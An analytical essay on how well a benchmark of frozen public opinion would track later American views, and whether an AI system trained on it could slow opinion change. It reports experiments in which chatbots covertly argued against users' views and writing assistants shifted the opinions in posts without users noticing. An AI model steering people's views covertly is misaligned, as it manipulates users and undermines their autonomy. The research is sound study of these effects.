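The objection about selection is weaker against a benchmark than against a historian, because a benchmark includes the whole set of questions. Someone who picks five GSS questions at random has a 59% chance of picking none that moved by 20 points or more. If opinion on the 1,498 questions in OpinionQA moved as much as it did on the GSS questions, about 150 of them would move by at least 20 points in 25 years, and about 15 by at least 39. The real numbers could be higher, because OpinionQA's questions come from Pew surveys, which follow current events more closely than the GSS does.

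These errors would hardly affect the mean score. Opinion on Rosenfeld's 483 questions moved by 8.3 points on average, which gives a mean score of 0.917. On the six about gay rights, it moved by 33 points on average. Without those six, the mean score would be 0.920, so the change in opinion on gay rights lowered it by only 0.003, far too little for anyone monitoring the score to notice.

Large errors were also concentrated in certain subjects. The 40 questions about race moved by 12 points on average, compared with 8 for the 73 about government and 6 for the ten about abortion. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, ranked 283 GSS variables by how much they differed between survey years and between generations. The top 25 included changes in people's lives, such as using computers and marrying less, as well as views on same-sex marriage, the morality of same-sex relations,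 free speech for gay men and atheists, housing discrimination, and whether white people may keep black people out of their neighbourhoods. Many of the worst errors in an old benchmark would therefore have been about how to treat people the majority had looked down on. A gay user of a system built on such a benchmark would have met several of these errors, while a user who asked only about taxes might have met none.

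### Small changes in one direction

Rosenfeld's averages measure only the size of changes in opinion. Hout's study, which covers 1972 to 2018, adds their direction. For each variable, he checked whether self-described liberals and conservatives answered differently. He then compared the tenth of respondents born earliest with the tenth born latest. On 62% of the 224 opinion variables, the recent generations gave more liberal answers, and on 5% they gave more conservative ones. Another 7% showed no trend, and on the remaining 26% liberals and conservatives gave much the same answers.

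Opinions also moved within generations, though less uniformly, with 51% becoming more liberal over the years and 11% more conservative. The changes in Hout's study were also mostly small. For the median variable, when people were born and when they answered together explain only about 3% of the differences between their answers.

A steady direction is compatible with small changes because the item score ignores direction. Imagine 100 questions on which opinion moves by five points each. All of them score 0.95. If half move in a liberal direction and half in a conservative one, the public is on balance as liberal as before. If 62 move in a liberal direction, 5 in a conservative one and 33 have no political lean, the net change is

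(62 − 5) × 5 / 100 ≈ 2.9 points per question

in a liberal direction. This matters when a system draws on many answers at once, for example to advise a school on how to treat its pupils. Errors in opposite directions would largely cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up. Since the 1970s, a freeze would have favoured conservatives on many more questions than liberals, even though most of its answers would have stayed close to current opinion.

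This finding may depend partly on how "liberal" is defined. Smith's *General Liberalism and Social Change in Post World War II America*, an earlier study of 111 trends up to 1978, listed readiness for reform as one mark of liberalism, so change was likely to count as liberal. Smith also admits that he probably judged old issues by the standards of his own time. Hout relies on how respondents described themselves, which avoids the first problem. But he notes in the compendium that liberals have tended to adopt new views before conservatives. While a new view is spreading, more liberals than conservatives hold it, so its spread counts as a liberal trend.

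Some trends did go the other way, however, so the direction is not only a matter of definition. Smith found that opinion became more liberal on race, religion, abortion and civil liberties, but more conservative on crime, taxes and public spending. A freeze would have pleased different people on the last three subjects than on the first four.

### Abortion and guns

Abortion is the best-known subject on which opinion has hardly moved. In 1972, 48.9% of Americans thought a poor woman who could not afford more children should be able to have a legal abortion. In 2016, 43.9% did. The item score is 0.95, the same as for Rosenfeld's median question. Of the 283 variables Hout ranks by total change, abortion is 237th and gun regulation 251st. Health care and help for the poor also rank low or in the middle. These issues are among those that divide the American parties most. Hout leaves open whether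 conflict prevents opinion from changing or a lack of change keeps the conflict going.

A benchmark would thus still have matched public opinion on some of the most disputed questions, but an almost even split would have given an AI system as little guidance as the 1965 answers on interracial marriage laws. Rosenfeld also cites research showing that views on abortion, like those on climate change, grew more polarised while the average stayed flat.

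Abortion opinion looks flat partly because the GSS began in 1972. Smith's figures, which include earlier polls, show support for legal abortion for poor women growing by about 2.7 points a year between 1962 and 1978. Most of that growth probably came before 1972, since the GSS found little afterwards. Page and Shapiro link growing acceptance of abortion to the number of women taking jobs and to reports that rubella and the drug thalidomide caused birth defects. Opponents of abortion would therefore have had good reason to welcome a freeze in the early 1960s, but would have gained little from one by 1972.

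Smaller swings continued after that. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations* (2026), which uses GSS data up to 2022, separates the effect of the survey year from those of age and generation. Opinion became more conservative in the 1980s, more liberal in the 1990s and sharply more conservative around 2000. It has gradually become more liberal since, and 2022 was the most favourable year for abortion rights in the series. The study found minimal differences between generations, so cohort replacement was not steadily moving opinion in either direction.

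The same study suggests that the liberal turn of the 1990s may have been a reaction to the political rhetoric of the 1980s and to several Supreme Court rulings on abortion. If so, the answers partly reflect what people thought of politics at the time. Opponents of abortion would prefer to freeze opinion in the early 2000s, while supporters would prefer 2022, and each side could claim that opinion on its chosen date was the public's true view.

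### The death penalty

American support for the death penalty rose a long way and then fell most of the way back. In 1966, Gallup found that 42% of Americans supported it for murderers, the lowest share since it began asking in 1936 (Miller 2026, *American death penalty support lowest in 55 years after botched execution*). Support rose to a record 80% in 1994. In a poll published in November 2026, 49% supported it and 45% opposed it, the first reading below half since 1971 (Jones 2026, *U.S. Death Penalty Support Drops Below Majority Level*).

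| Freeze date | In favour | Item score against 1994 | Item score against 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 42% | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| 1971 | 49% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1994 | 80% | – | 0.69 |

A benchmark set in 1971 would have been 31 points off public opinion in 1994 but would match it exactly in 2026. As with worry about climate change, replacing the benchmark when it looked most out of date would have been a mistake. Rosenfeld's method compares only the first and last readings, so it would show no change between 1971 and 2026. He acknowledges that it understates reversals. In a more extreme case he cites, the share of Americans who named civil rights as the country's most important problem rose from about 5% to 50% within 1963 and was back below 20% by 1965.

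In 1994, opponents of the death penalty would have welcomed a benchmark from 1966, when most of the public did not support executions. Today its supporters would prefer one from 1994, when more of the public agreed with them. Neither group could easily defend a freeze on principle, since each would reject a freeze at the date the other prefers.

The decline since 1994 is also less certain than Gallup's series suggests. Oliphant and Cerda (2026), in *Most Americans Favor the Death Penalty for Those Convicted of Murder*, report a Pew survey from July 2026 in which 66% were in favour, up from 60% in April 2021. Most of the 17-point gap between Pew and Gallup is probably because Pew's survey was mainly online, while Gallup's series comes from telephone interviews. When Pew ran both kinds of survey at about the same time in 2019 and 2020, support was 9 to 13 points lower by telephone, perhaps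 because respondents were speaking to an interviewer.

The dates may explain a little more of the gap between the polls, because Gallup's followed a failed execution in Tennessee, and campaigners quoted by Miller say that botched executions have horrified the public. But Gallup's figure was only three points lower than a year earlier, which could be due to chance. A benchmark set in 2026 would record a clear majority for the death penalty if its designers used Pew's survey and an almost evenly divided public if they used Gallup's.

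Gallup also asks whether the death penalty is morally acceptable. Hands Off Cain's *USA* (2026), a notice from a group that campaigns against executions, reports that 71% of respondents said it was in 2006 and 52% in 2026. A benchmark set in 2005 would probably have been about as far from current opinion on this question as on some of the gay rights questions where opinion moved more slowly than on marriage, and a freeze would have preserved the harsher view.

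New evidence would not have corrected this item, because many supporters do not rely on a factual claim that research could refute. In Pew's survey, 66% of adults favoured the death penalty but only 39% said that it deters serious crime, so at least 27% supported it without believing that it deters. Most adults (68%) called it morally justified for a crime like murder. A system that fixed these values and updated only its facts would have kept supporting executions even if studies had shown that they prevent no murders.

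### Marijuana

According to Hout, 20% of Americans wanted marijuana to be legal in 1973, and 17% did in 1987. A benchmark set in 1973 would have scored 0.97 after 14 years, better than most. By 2018, support was 67% and the same benchmark would have scored 0.53, about the same as the answer on same-sex marriage from 1988. So an item can score well after 14 years and still score very badly later.

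The 0.97 also covers a period in which support for legalising marijuana both rose and fell. Smith's figures show support growing by about two points a year between 1969 and 1978. At that pace a majority would have backed legalisation by the end of the 1980s, but support fell in every generation during that decade. Smith had seen no sign that most of the liberal changes since the war would soon reverse, and was largely right, but marijuana was an exception.

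Differences between generations would have helped a forecaster. Half of the people born in 1954 favoured legalisation in 1973, when only a fifth of all adults did, and later generations held similar views. But cohort replacement could not have produced the increase from 36% in 2006 to about two-thirds in 2018. Hout's compendium shows that most of that increase came from people of all ages changing their minds.

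A freeze at any date between 1973 and 2006 would have locked in a majority against legalising marijuana. Opponents of legal marijuana would have welcomed this, partly because they dislike the drug. Some may also think that the earlier majority was right and that the public's change of mind will harm its health. The size of the change does not show whether they are correct.

### Stricter views on affairs and on racist speech

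While Americans became more tolerant of sex before marriage and between people of the same sex, they became stricter about affairs. Hout reports that 69% called extramarital sex "always wrong" in 1976 and 84% did in 2018, an item score of 0.85. A system that followed the 1976 answer would have been slightly more lenient towards unfaithful spouses than the public is now. Hardly anyone campaigns for such leniency, so few people would have defended this part of a freeze.

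Support for free speech has moved in both directions, depending on the speaker. Young Americans are now much more willing than their elders to let an atheist or a gay man give a speech, teach in a college or keep a book in the public library. But people born since about 1980 are slightly less willing than earlier generations to allow a racist to do these things. Someone who wants everybody to have the same right to speak might welcome an older benchmark on racist speakers but reject it on gay speakers, and a freeze of the whole record would lock in both.

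### Answers about current events and leaders

Opinion on military spending changed faster than opinion on same-sex marriage. Hout reports that as the Vietnam War was winding down, only 11% of Americans thought the country was spending too little on defence. In 1980, 60% did, and the share fell again in the mid-1980s. An answer from the early 1970s would have scored 0.51 by 1980. People who wanted a smaller army would have preferred a freeze in the early 1970s to one in 1980, and people who wanted a larger army would have preferred the reverse.

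Such swings are rare. Page and Shapiro examined 173 questions that pollsters had asked often enough to detect them, and found that opinion on 31 (18%) had changed significantly in opposite directions within a few years. They also argue that most changes in policy opinion are sensible responses to events and new information. If so, people may have changed their answers on defence spending without changing their values, as Democrats may have done on climate policy between the Biden and Trump presidencies.

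Confidence in institutions poses the same difficulty over a longer period. In the GSS, people rate their confidence in "the people running" each institution. Confidence in the press fell between 1973 and 2018, by which time almost half of adults had "hardly any". In 2016, by Rosenfeld's figures, 53% had hardly any confidence in Congress and 42% had hardly any in the executive branch. Answers to these questions were among those that had changed most since the 1970s. Only 19% had hardly any confidence in the Supreme Court. Confidence in medicine and science held up until 2018, and confidence in the military grew.

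Averages can also hide how elections change trust in government. According to Hout's compendium, many people's confidence in Congress and the executive branch depends on whether their own party is in power. When power changes hands, the two parties' supporters swap positions and the average hardly moves. A benchmark that stored each party's answers separately would therefore be wrong about both as soon as the other party won, though its national average might still look accurate.

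Editors and members of Congress would presumably welcome freezing public trust at its early-1970s level, as would anyone who thinks a country is hard to govern when its citizens believe nobody. Their critics would reply that the institutions lost that trust through their own conduct. Most of the people who ran the press in 1973 had also left it long before 2018, so a system that kept recommending the old level of trust would apply the public's judgement of them to their successors.

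## Whether a frozen benchmark would have held opinion in place

No AI system ran on the public's answers from 1960, 1990 or 2005, so every item score so far compares old answers with later opinion that no frozen system had influenced. If people had consulted such a system for decades, their later answers might have been different. The size of the difference would have depended above all on how developers and institutions used the benchmark.

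### A score, a training target and a rule

If developers only compare a system's answers with the record, note the score and release the system anyway, the benchmark hardly affects the public. A system that gave the public's 2016 answers on same-sex marriage would have scored 0.52 against the record of 1988, and its developers would have had to decide whether the system or the record was at fault. Used this way, the benchmark lags behind opinion but doesn't hold it back. It starts to hold opinion back if developers retrain the system to raise its score, or if a regulator bans systems that score too low.

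If developers train a system to give the old answers, everyone who consults it gets those answers. An assistant trained on the 1990 answers might have told a teenager that same-sex relations are wrong, or toned down a student's essay defending them. This could slow both conversion and cohort replacement. It could also weaken other causes of changing opinion. For example, if the assistant had advised gay people against coming out, fewer people would have known that a friend was gay.

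An institution that uses the benchmark as a rule for decisions can also keep a practice in place without changing anyone's mind. A court that followed the 1958 answer on interracial marriage would very likely not have ruled as the Supreme Court did in *Loving v. Virginia*. Software that used that answer to reject interracial couples as tenants would have kept rejecting them after most people came to approve of such marriages.

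Rules may affect opinion too. If early restrictions on smoking helped build support for further bans, a system that blocked those restrictions might also have slowed the change in opinion. The ruling in *Loving*, however, did not visibly build support in this way.

### A simple model of the pull

A toy model shows how strong the influence of a trained system would have to be. It is only an illustration and does not come from a study. Suppose that support for something would grow by d percentage points a year without the system. The system keeps giving the frozen answer, which pulls support back, and the pull grows as opinion moves away, because more people then hold views that the system's answers contradict. If p0 is support at the freeze date, x is support now, and a is the share of the gap between them that the system closes each year, then

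yearly change in x = d − a(x − p0)

and support after t years is

x(t) = p0 + (d/a)(1 − e^(−at))

For same-sex marriage, p0 is 11.6%, the level of support in the 1988 GSS, and d is 1.76 points a year, the slope of the straight line Rosenfeld fitted to the later surveys.

| Share of the gap closed each year (a) | Support after 28 years | Years until half are in favour | Highest level support can reach |
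|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no pull) | 61% | 22 | no limit below 100% |
| 0.02 | 49% | 29 | nearly 100% |
| 0.04 | 41% | 52 | 56% |
| 0.1 | 28% | never | 29% |

Support stops growing at p0 + d/a, where the pull cancels the trend. If a is above about 0.046, that level is below 50% and a majority never forms. If a is lower, the freeze only delays the majority, though the delay can be long.

These values of a are assumptions, since nobody has measured it, and the model would not help anyone notice its effect early. With a at 0.02, support after ten years would be 27.6% instead of 29.2%, a difference too small for an ordinary poll to detect. After 28 years the difference would be almost 12 points, but there would still be no second, unfrozen country to compare the result with.

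### How far chatbots move opinion

Recent experiments show that chatbots can be very persuasive when researchers instruct them to persuade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with ordinary people, champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, mostly about British policy. The AI systems changed people's views more than any of these groups. Of the people who at first opposed the position being argued, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the type of persuader.

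The AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. An AI system limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters the researchers had coached. The number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. A frozen system could therefore produce arguments for an old view faster than a campaigner could answer them, though the campaigner could use AI too.

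Most of the effect fades, however. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again after a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points on a 100-point agreement scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained after one month.

Changes in moral judgements may last longer, but the evidence is thin. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then argued for a stricter or more lenient view. When it argued for strictness, the average rating on a nine-point scale rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from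 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. But the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people repeat them. Teng and colleagues say further checks ruled this out, but with so few participants the result needs repeating.

The best evidence on everyday chatbot use is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026). Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 people used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

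Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, which is small enough to be chance. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would have shifted about 1 vote in 100, and the open conversation about 21.

The effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it is close to everyday conversations about work and money, and partway through they added economic news and suggested topics to prompt more of these conversations. Even so, 40% of the group never came across the message. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%. An assistant with frozen views on abortion would therefore have had few occasions to express them, although advice about family and relationships might have brought up homosexuality or interracial marriage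 more often.

The effect also showed no clear sign of building up. Opinion did not drift further each week, and people whose usual conversations offered more openings heard the arguments more than twice as often but were no more persuaded. This matters because the toy model assumes that each year's pull adds to the last. Suppose instead that a system shifts support by a fixed number of points, b, for as long as people use it. Support then runs parallel to the line it would have followed anyway, and the delay is

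delay = b / d

With d at 1.76 points a year, a 1-point shift delays a majority by about seven months and a 21-point shift delays it by 12 years, but neither would prevent it. The 21-point shift would require everyone to be fresh from a persuasive conversation all the time.

The conclusion would be different if the lasting part of the effect accumulated. The 1.9 points that remained after ten months are slightly more than the yearly growth in support for same-sex marriage. One long conversation a year with every adult might then roughly cancel the trend, if the remainder never faded further and a point of average agreement corresponded to a point of public support. No experiment has run long enough to test this. The experiments have also studied only adults, so they provide little evidence about children who grow up with an assistant. A freeze could influence those children's views and so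 slow the change in opinion that comes from younger cohorts replacing older ones.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

A frozen system would influence people through ordinary tasks such as editing and explaining, even if its developers never told it to persuade anybody. *Reactive Writers* (2026), a paper on how people engage with ideas when they write with AI, cites earlier findings that opinionated writing assistants shift both what people write and what they think afterwards, often without their noticing.

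For *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 disputed topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still shifted the opinions in the posts, for example in favour of gun control. The direction of the shift was only moderately related to the opinion a model gave when asked directly. On atheism, models that expressed a favourable opinion tended to make posts less favourable. A system trained to give the survey answers of 1990 might therefore not shift the posts it edits towards the opinions of 1990, and a developer who checked only its survey answers would not notice this.

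Tsirtsis and colleagues also built a mathematical model of what such editing does to a social network. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The AI system moves each opinion part of the way towards a fixed point ν before others see it:

opinion that others see = m × real opinion + (1 − m) × ν

People then form their views partly from their own original opinion, which has weight λ, and partly from what they see of others. The system acts as an "invisible neighbor" of everyone in the network, whose opinion never changes. If everybody has the same λ and influence is evenly balanced, the long-run shift in average opinion is

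shift = one-off bias × (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

where the one-off bias is how far a single round of editing moves the average. Suppose that average opinion would be 0.50 without the system, that ν is 0.12, and that the system moves each post a tenth of the way towards ν. A single round moves the average by only 0.038. If people give their original opinion a weight of 0.3, the average ends up at 0.43, and if they give it a weight of 0.1, it ends up at 0.32. In simulations on real social networks, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

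A small bias could matter more than experiments on single users suggest, because people pass it on. But the size of the effect depends on λ, whose value Tsirtsis and colleagues assumed. Their model also leaves out births, deaths and outside events, so it shows how far a fixed system can move a settled population, but not whether it can stop a trend.

### *The Lock-in Hypothesis*

Updating a system continually has a danger of its own. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that AI systems learn beliefs from their users and repeat them back, and that each side then mistakes the other for an independent source. In their mathematical model, an AI system and its users estimate an unknown quantity. Each user has some evidence. The system combines everyone's views and reports the result, and the users treat the report as new evidence although it already contains their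 own views. With N − 1 users, the group becomes confident of a false answer if

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

where λ1 is the weight the system gives each user's view and λ2 is the weight each user gives the system's. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group, so a system with millions of users does not automatically cross the threshold.

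A complete freeze sets λ1 to zero because the system no longer learns from its users, so the loop cannot run. In this model, people's own evidence would come to outweigh a frozen adviser's, since theirs keeps accumulating while the adviser's stays the same. This is an advantage of a freeze on questions such as whether smoking causes cancer. It is less clear that it applies to whether same-sex relations are wrong, because people do not repeatedly measure that. If developers scored a system against an old record but kept training it on users' ratings, the loop would remain.

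Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted, which learned its views from the group. On all four topics, which came from a Reddit debating forum, the simulated people ended up clustered near one extreme. However, they saw no new evidence, and a language model told to trust an authority may defer more easily than a person would.

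Data from real use gave mixed results. The researchers analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a year-long record of people using a site that gave access to ChatGPT's models, to measure how varied users' messages were on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. By the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of three model updates, which is what a feedback loop would produce. Among the most active users, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

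Qiu and colleagues say they do not know why the declines happened and call the evidence preliminary. People could also send a chatbot a narrower range of ideas without changing their opinions. The study is a reason to watch for lock-in when systems learn from their users, but it is weak evidence that a frozen system would cause lock-in.

### People who argue, ignore or leave

People also argue with AI systems, ignore them and replace them, which the toy model doesn't include. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) studied how people and a language model influence each other, in an experiment where 266 people either debated controversial topics with the model or read its statements. A system trained on old answers might drop them in a long argument with a determined user.

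Users may also stop trusting a system that keeps pressing a view. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, people whom the chatbot had covertly tried to persuade rated it as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They used it about as much as the other participants during the study, but the researchers were paying them to use it.

When several systems compete, people can choose one they agree with. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) let participants choose between fact-checking chatbots with different political leanings, and their choices were consistent with earlier findings that people prefer fact-checkers who confirm what they already think. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) considers what happens when such choices feed back into training. A frozen assistant with competitors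 would probably lose the users whose views had changed since the freeze.

This would weaken its influence on the public as a whole, but not necessarily on those who stayed. Much of the change on homosexuality came from people who had once disapproved and later changed their minds. Fewer of them might have done so if they had stayed with an assistant that reflected their old view. Even if a freeze only kept people who already agreed with it from changing their minds, it could still have slowed the change considerably.

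People would also find it harder to leave a frozen system if the law made every developer use the same benchmark, or if a school or employer chose the system. A couple whose application the system rejected could not ignore its decision. Voters could repeal the requirement, but a majority for repeal would have to form while people were using the system. In the toy model with *a* above 0.046, support for same-sex marriage never reaches half, so voters would have to oppose the freeze for some other reason.

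### Language models trained on old text

The closest thing to an AI system with the values of the past is a language model trained only on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens (word fragments) of English text from before 1931. It warns that the model's output may offend people because it reflects the values of those texts. It also lists similar projects, including Ranke-4B and Mr. Chatterbox. Hardly anyone relies on these models for advice, so they cannot show how a frozen system affects public opinion, but they do show how hard it is to build one.

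A filter removed documents that seemed too recent, but an earlier version of talkie could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws he had signed. The larger version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Such information can come from modern introductions to old books, documents with the wrong date, or modern software for reading scanned pages, which can insert modern facts into the text.

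Training the model to hold conversations introduced more modern influence. Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette books, letter-writing manuals and encyclopedias, but then used one of Anthropic's current Claude models to judge talkie's answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this shapes its behaviour anachronistically. After this training, a smaller version answered in modern-style lists. A benchmark frozen at 2022 could face a similar problem if developers used newer AI systems to train a model on it.

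It would be much cheaper to tell a modern model to answer as people did in the past. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tried this with books from 1905 to 1914. When they gave GPT-4o passages to continue in the same style, a program that estimates the date of a text placed most of its continuations in the twenty-first century. Further training on period passages produced imitations that passed the program's test but did not fool expert readers. Shown one real passage and three imitations, the readers picked the real one 56% of the time and the specially trained model's imitation 30% of the time. Underwood and colleagues also built GPT-1914, trained only on books from 1880 to 1914. It matched the period's style much better than GPT-4o did but was less coherent.

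Checking whether a model has stayed in the past is also difficult. Three experts judged whether answers could have come from a writer in 1914, and often had to do research to decide. One of their problems was "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?" With a survey benchmark, auditors could at least compare a system's answers with the recorded shares of people who gave each answer. But for anything the survey didn't cover, they would have to make the same kind of judgement as the experts, which would get harder as fewer people remembered the time of the freeze.

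Old text is also a poor substitute for public opinion, because it records the views of people who published. Nobody can measure the gap for talkie, since regular opinion polls began only in the mid-1930s. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs are "Time Capsules" for Tracking Societal Bias Through Books*, Madhusudan, Morabito and colleagues (2025) studied a period that polls cover. They trained modern language models on 593 popular novels published between 1950 and 2019, with a separate version for each decade. They then had each version complete sentences about people in particular roles, 50 times per sentence.

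Some results moved in the same direction as the polls. In one model, Llama 3, a woman's fiancé was also a woman in 2% of completions from the 1950s version, in none from the versions for the next three decades, and in 12% from the 2010s version. Other results did not move with the polls. The share of completions with a black mathematician fell from 28% in the 1950s version to 6% in the 2010s version, while public approval of interracial marriage rose steeply.

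The novels and the polls measure different things, and the fall is from 14 of 50 completions to 3 of 50. Still, someone using the novels to trace the public's racial attitudes could have got the direction of change wrong. Madhusudan and colleagues caution that bestsellers may not reflect the full range of public attitudes. The novelists in their collection were also mostly white, heterosexual and Christian, with more men than women.

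### ProgressGym's three tasks

*ProgressGym* uses old text for a different purpose, to test whether an AI system can keep up with changing values. Its makers trained language models on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, and these models stand in for the people of their time. A questionnaire turns each model's answers into 19 numbers, such as how much weight it gives to a particular moral rule, so that the makers can compare the values of two models. There are three tasks:

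- In Follow, the AI system receives the preferences of each century in turn and has to stay close to them.
- In Predict, it receives the same information but scores better the closer it comes to the values of later centuries.
- In Coevolve, influence runs both ways. The model standing in for the public also trains on the AI system's output, and the score depends on how close the public's values come to those of later centuries.

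Coevolve comes closest to testing whether a freeze would have held opinion in place, but its published results include no frozen system. They compare only systems that follow current values with systems that forecast future ones. Forecasting had no consistent advantage. On all three tasks, the simplest forecasting method scored lower than plain following, a more elaborate forecast, or both. In one version of Coevolve, for example, the elaborate forecast scored 38.96, following scored 36.65 and the simple forecast scored 36.54.

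The developers call these results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models only partly reflect real trends in values. Each step also covers a century, which is longer than the time from 1960 to 2022. Running a frozen system through Coevolve would be a useful first experiment, but the outcome would depend heavily on how easily one language model changes another.

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), a survey of alignment research, groups *ProgressGym* with other methods that let a system respond to gradual changes in norms. One of these other methods checks whether different groups are satisfied over a series of decisions instead of after each one. Tianyi Qiu, who led *ProgressGym*, later worked on *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, which used records of people using chatbots instead of centuries of text.

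Qiu and colleagues now propose randomised experiments, for instance with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some users. Researchers could test a freeze this way by giving one group an assistant with the public's answers from 2005 and another group an up-to-date one. They would need years to learn whether the assistant's pull on opinion accumulates, and the first group would get outdated advice throughout.

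## Whether later opinion is the right judge of earlier opinion

The retrospective test compares an old answer with a later one and treats the difference as an error in the old one. This requires a reason to trust the later answer, because the score is the same whichever answer is assumed to be correct. On interracial marriage, the 1958 and 2021 answers score 0.10 against each other, so someone in 1958 who saw the 2021 poll could have used the same formula to conclude that the public of 2021 was badly wrong.

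### Why history looks like progress

People who accept the mainstream morality of their own time will think it closer to the truth than the morality of earlier times. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?*, calls this close to true by definition. The same would have been true of a Spartan warrior or a Virginia plantation owner.

Schwitzgebel imagines a culture's values as 26 numbers between −1 and +1, one of which might be how much it values racial equality. On what he calls the Random Walk Theory, these numbers wander by chance and no set of values is better than another. People would still look back and see progress. In a simple random walk, the typical gap between two dates is

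typical gap = s × √t

where s is the typical change in one year and t is the number of years between the dates. Suppose that support for something moves by 2 points a year, up or down at random. The typical gap from 2022 is then 16 points for 1960, 11 for 1990 and 8 for 2005. Seen from 2022, the public would seem to have been approaching the right answer for six decades, though nothing was guiding it. The public of 2084 would typically be as far from 2022 as the public of 1960 was, and people who still held the values of 2022 would call that decline.

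Over a long enough period, real progress should look different from random change. Schwitzgebel argues that if some values are objectively right, societies far from them should tend to move towards them, and societies that reach them should tend to stay. American opinion on interracial marriage fits this pattern so far, but opinion on the death penalty, which reversed direction, does not. But sixty years in one country is a short test. Schwitzgebel accepts that a random trend can have enough momentum to last for decades or centuries, and would prefer to compare many cultures over much longer periods. Even a worldwide trend could have a cause unrelated to morality, such as the spread of capitalism.

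Hindsight also distorts the test, because whoever runs it knows how each question turned out. They may choose questions whose outcome they like, and the winning arguments may seem stronger than they seemed at the time. It would be fairer to choose the questions before looking at the later answers, and to ask what reasons people had at the freeze date to doubt the majority. That would reduce the bias in choosing questions, but the tester would still judge those reasons by present-day values.

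In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, Holden Karnofsky responds to the charge that talk of moral progress is circular. By progress he means changes that a person considers improvements because they result from better knowledge or reasoning, or for some other good reason, and not just any change that happens over time. He doesn't think morality is objective, but he cares what he would think of his own choices after learning and reflecting more. On this account, a later opinion has no authority merely because it is later, and one has to ask what people learned in between. Karnofsky concedes that he has little to offer someone who regards the growing acceptance of homosexuality as a random change.

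### The inductive argument from past error

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that people today are probably committing some grave wrong without knowing it. A moral catastrophe, in Williams's sense, is serious wrongdoing on a large scale for which many members of a society share responsibility. The argument has five steps:

1. People can do grave wrong unknowingly, even while following the moral views of their society.
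2. Almost every past society did so, for example through slavery, needless wars or torture.
3. Many of the people responsible sincerely believed that they were acting well.
4. People today are in much the same position when they judge their own values.
5. People today therefore probably have grave moral blind spots too.

The Romans, for instance, thought themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice. This was an advance, but they still owned slaves and crucified people.

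The first step assumes that there are moral truths beyond what a society believes, and Williams addresses the argument to people who accept this. The second step needs only the premise that some past or present majority was wrong. This avoids using today's values to condemn the past, which may look circular because the conclusion casts doubt on today's values. In 1958, 94% of Americans disapproved of interracial marriage, and in 2021, 94% approved of it. If the question has a right answer, at least one of these majorities was wrong, and the argument doesn't need to establish which.

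The fourth step is easier to dispute, because people today have more scientific knowledge than the Romans had and a longer record of mistakes to learn from. Williams accepts that some generation may be the first to get everything right, and so claims only that the conclusion is probable. But ours is probably not that generation, since its parents would most likely have got nearly everything right, and Williams's own parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

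A second argument is that a long list of moral claims is likely to contain an error even when each one is probably right. Someone who is 95% sure of each of 15 independent moral claims should be only 0.95^15, or 46%, sure that all of them are right. A benchmark may contain many more moral questions. With 100, even 99% confidence in each answer leaves only a 37% chance that all the answers are right. Survey answers are not independent, since people who agree on one question often agree on others. If errors cluster, a perfect record is more likely than these figures suggest, but so is a record with many errors.

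These arguments are good reason to expect errors in any snapshot of public values, but they do not show which answers are wrong. Williams points out that a society can go wrong in opposite directions on the same subject, such as by punishing criminals too harshly or too leniently, or by fighting too many foreign wars or too few. Designers who accepted the argument therefore could not correct a benchmark by moving all its answers in one direction.

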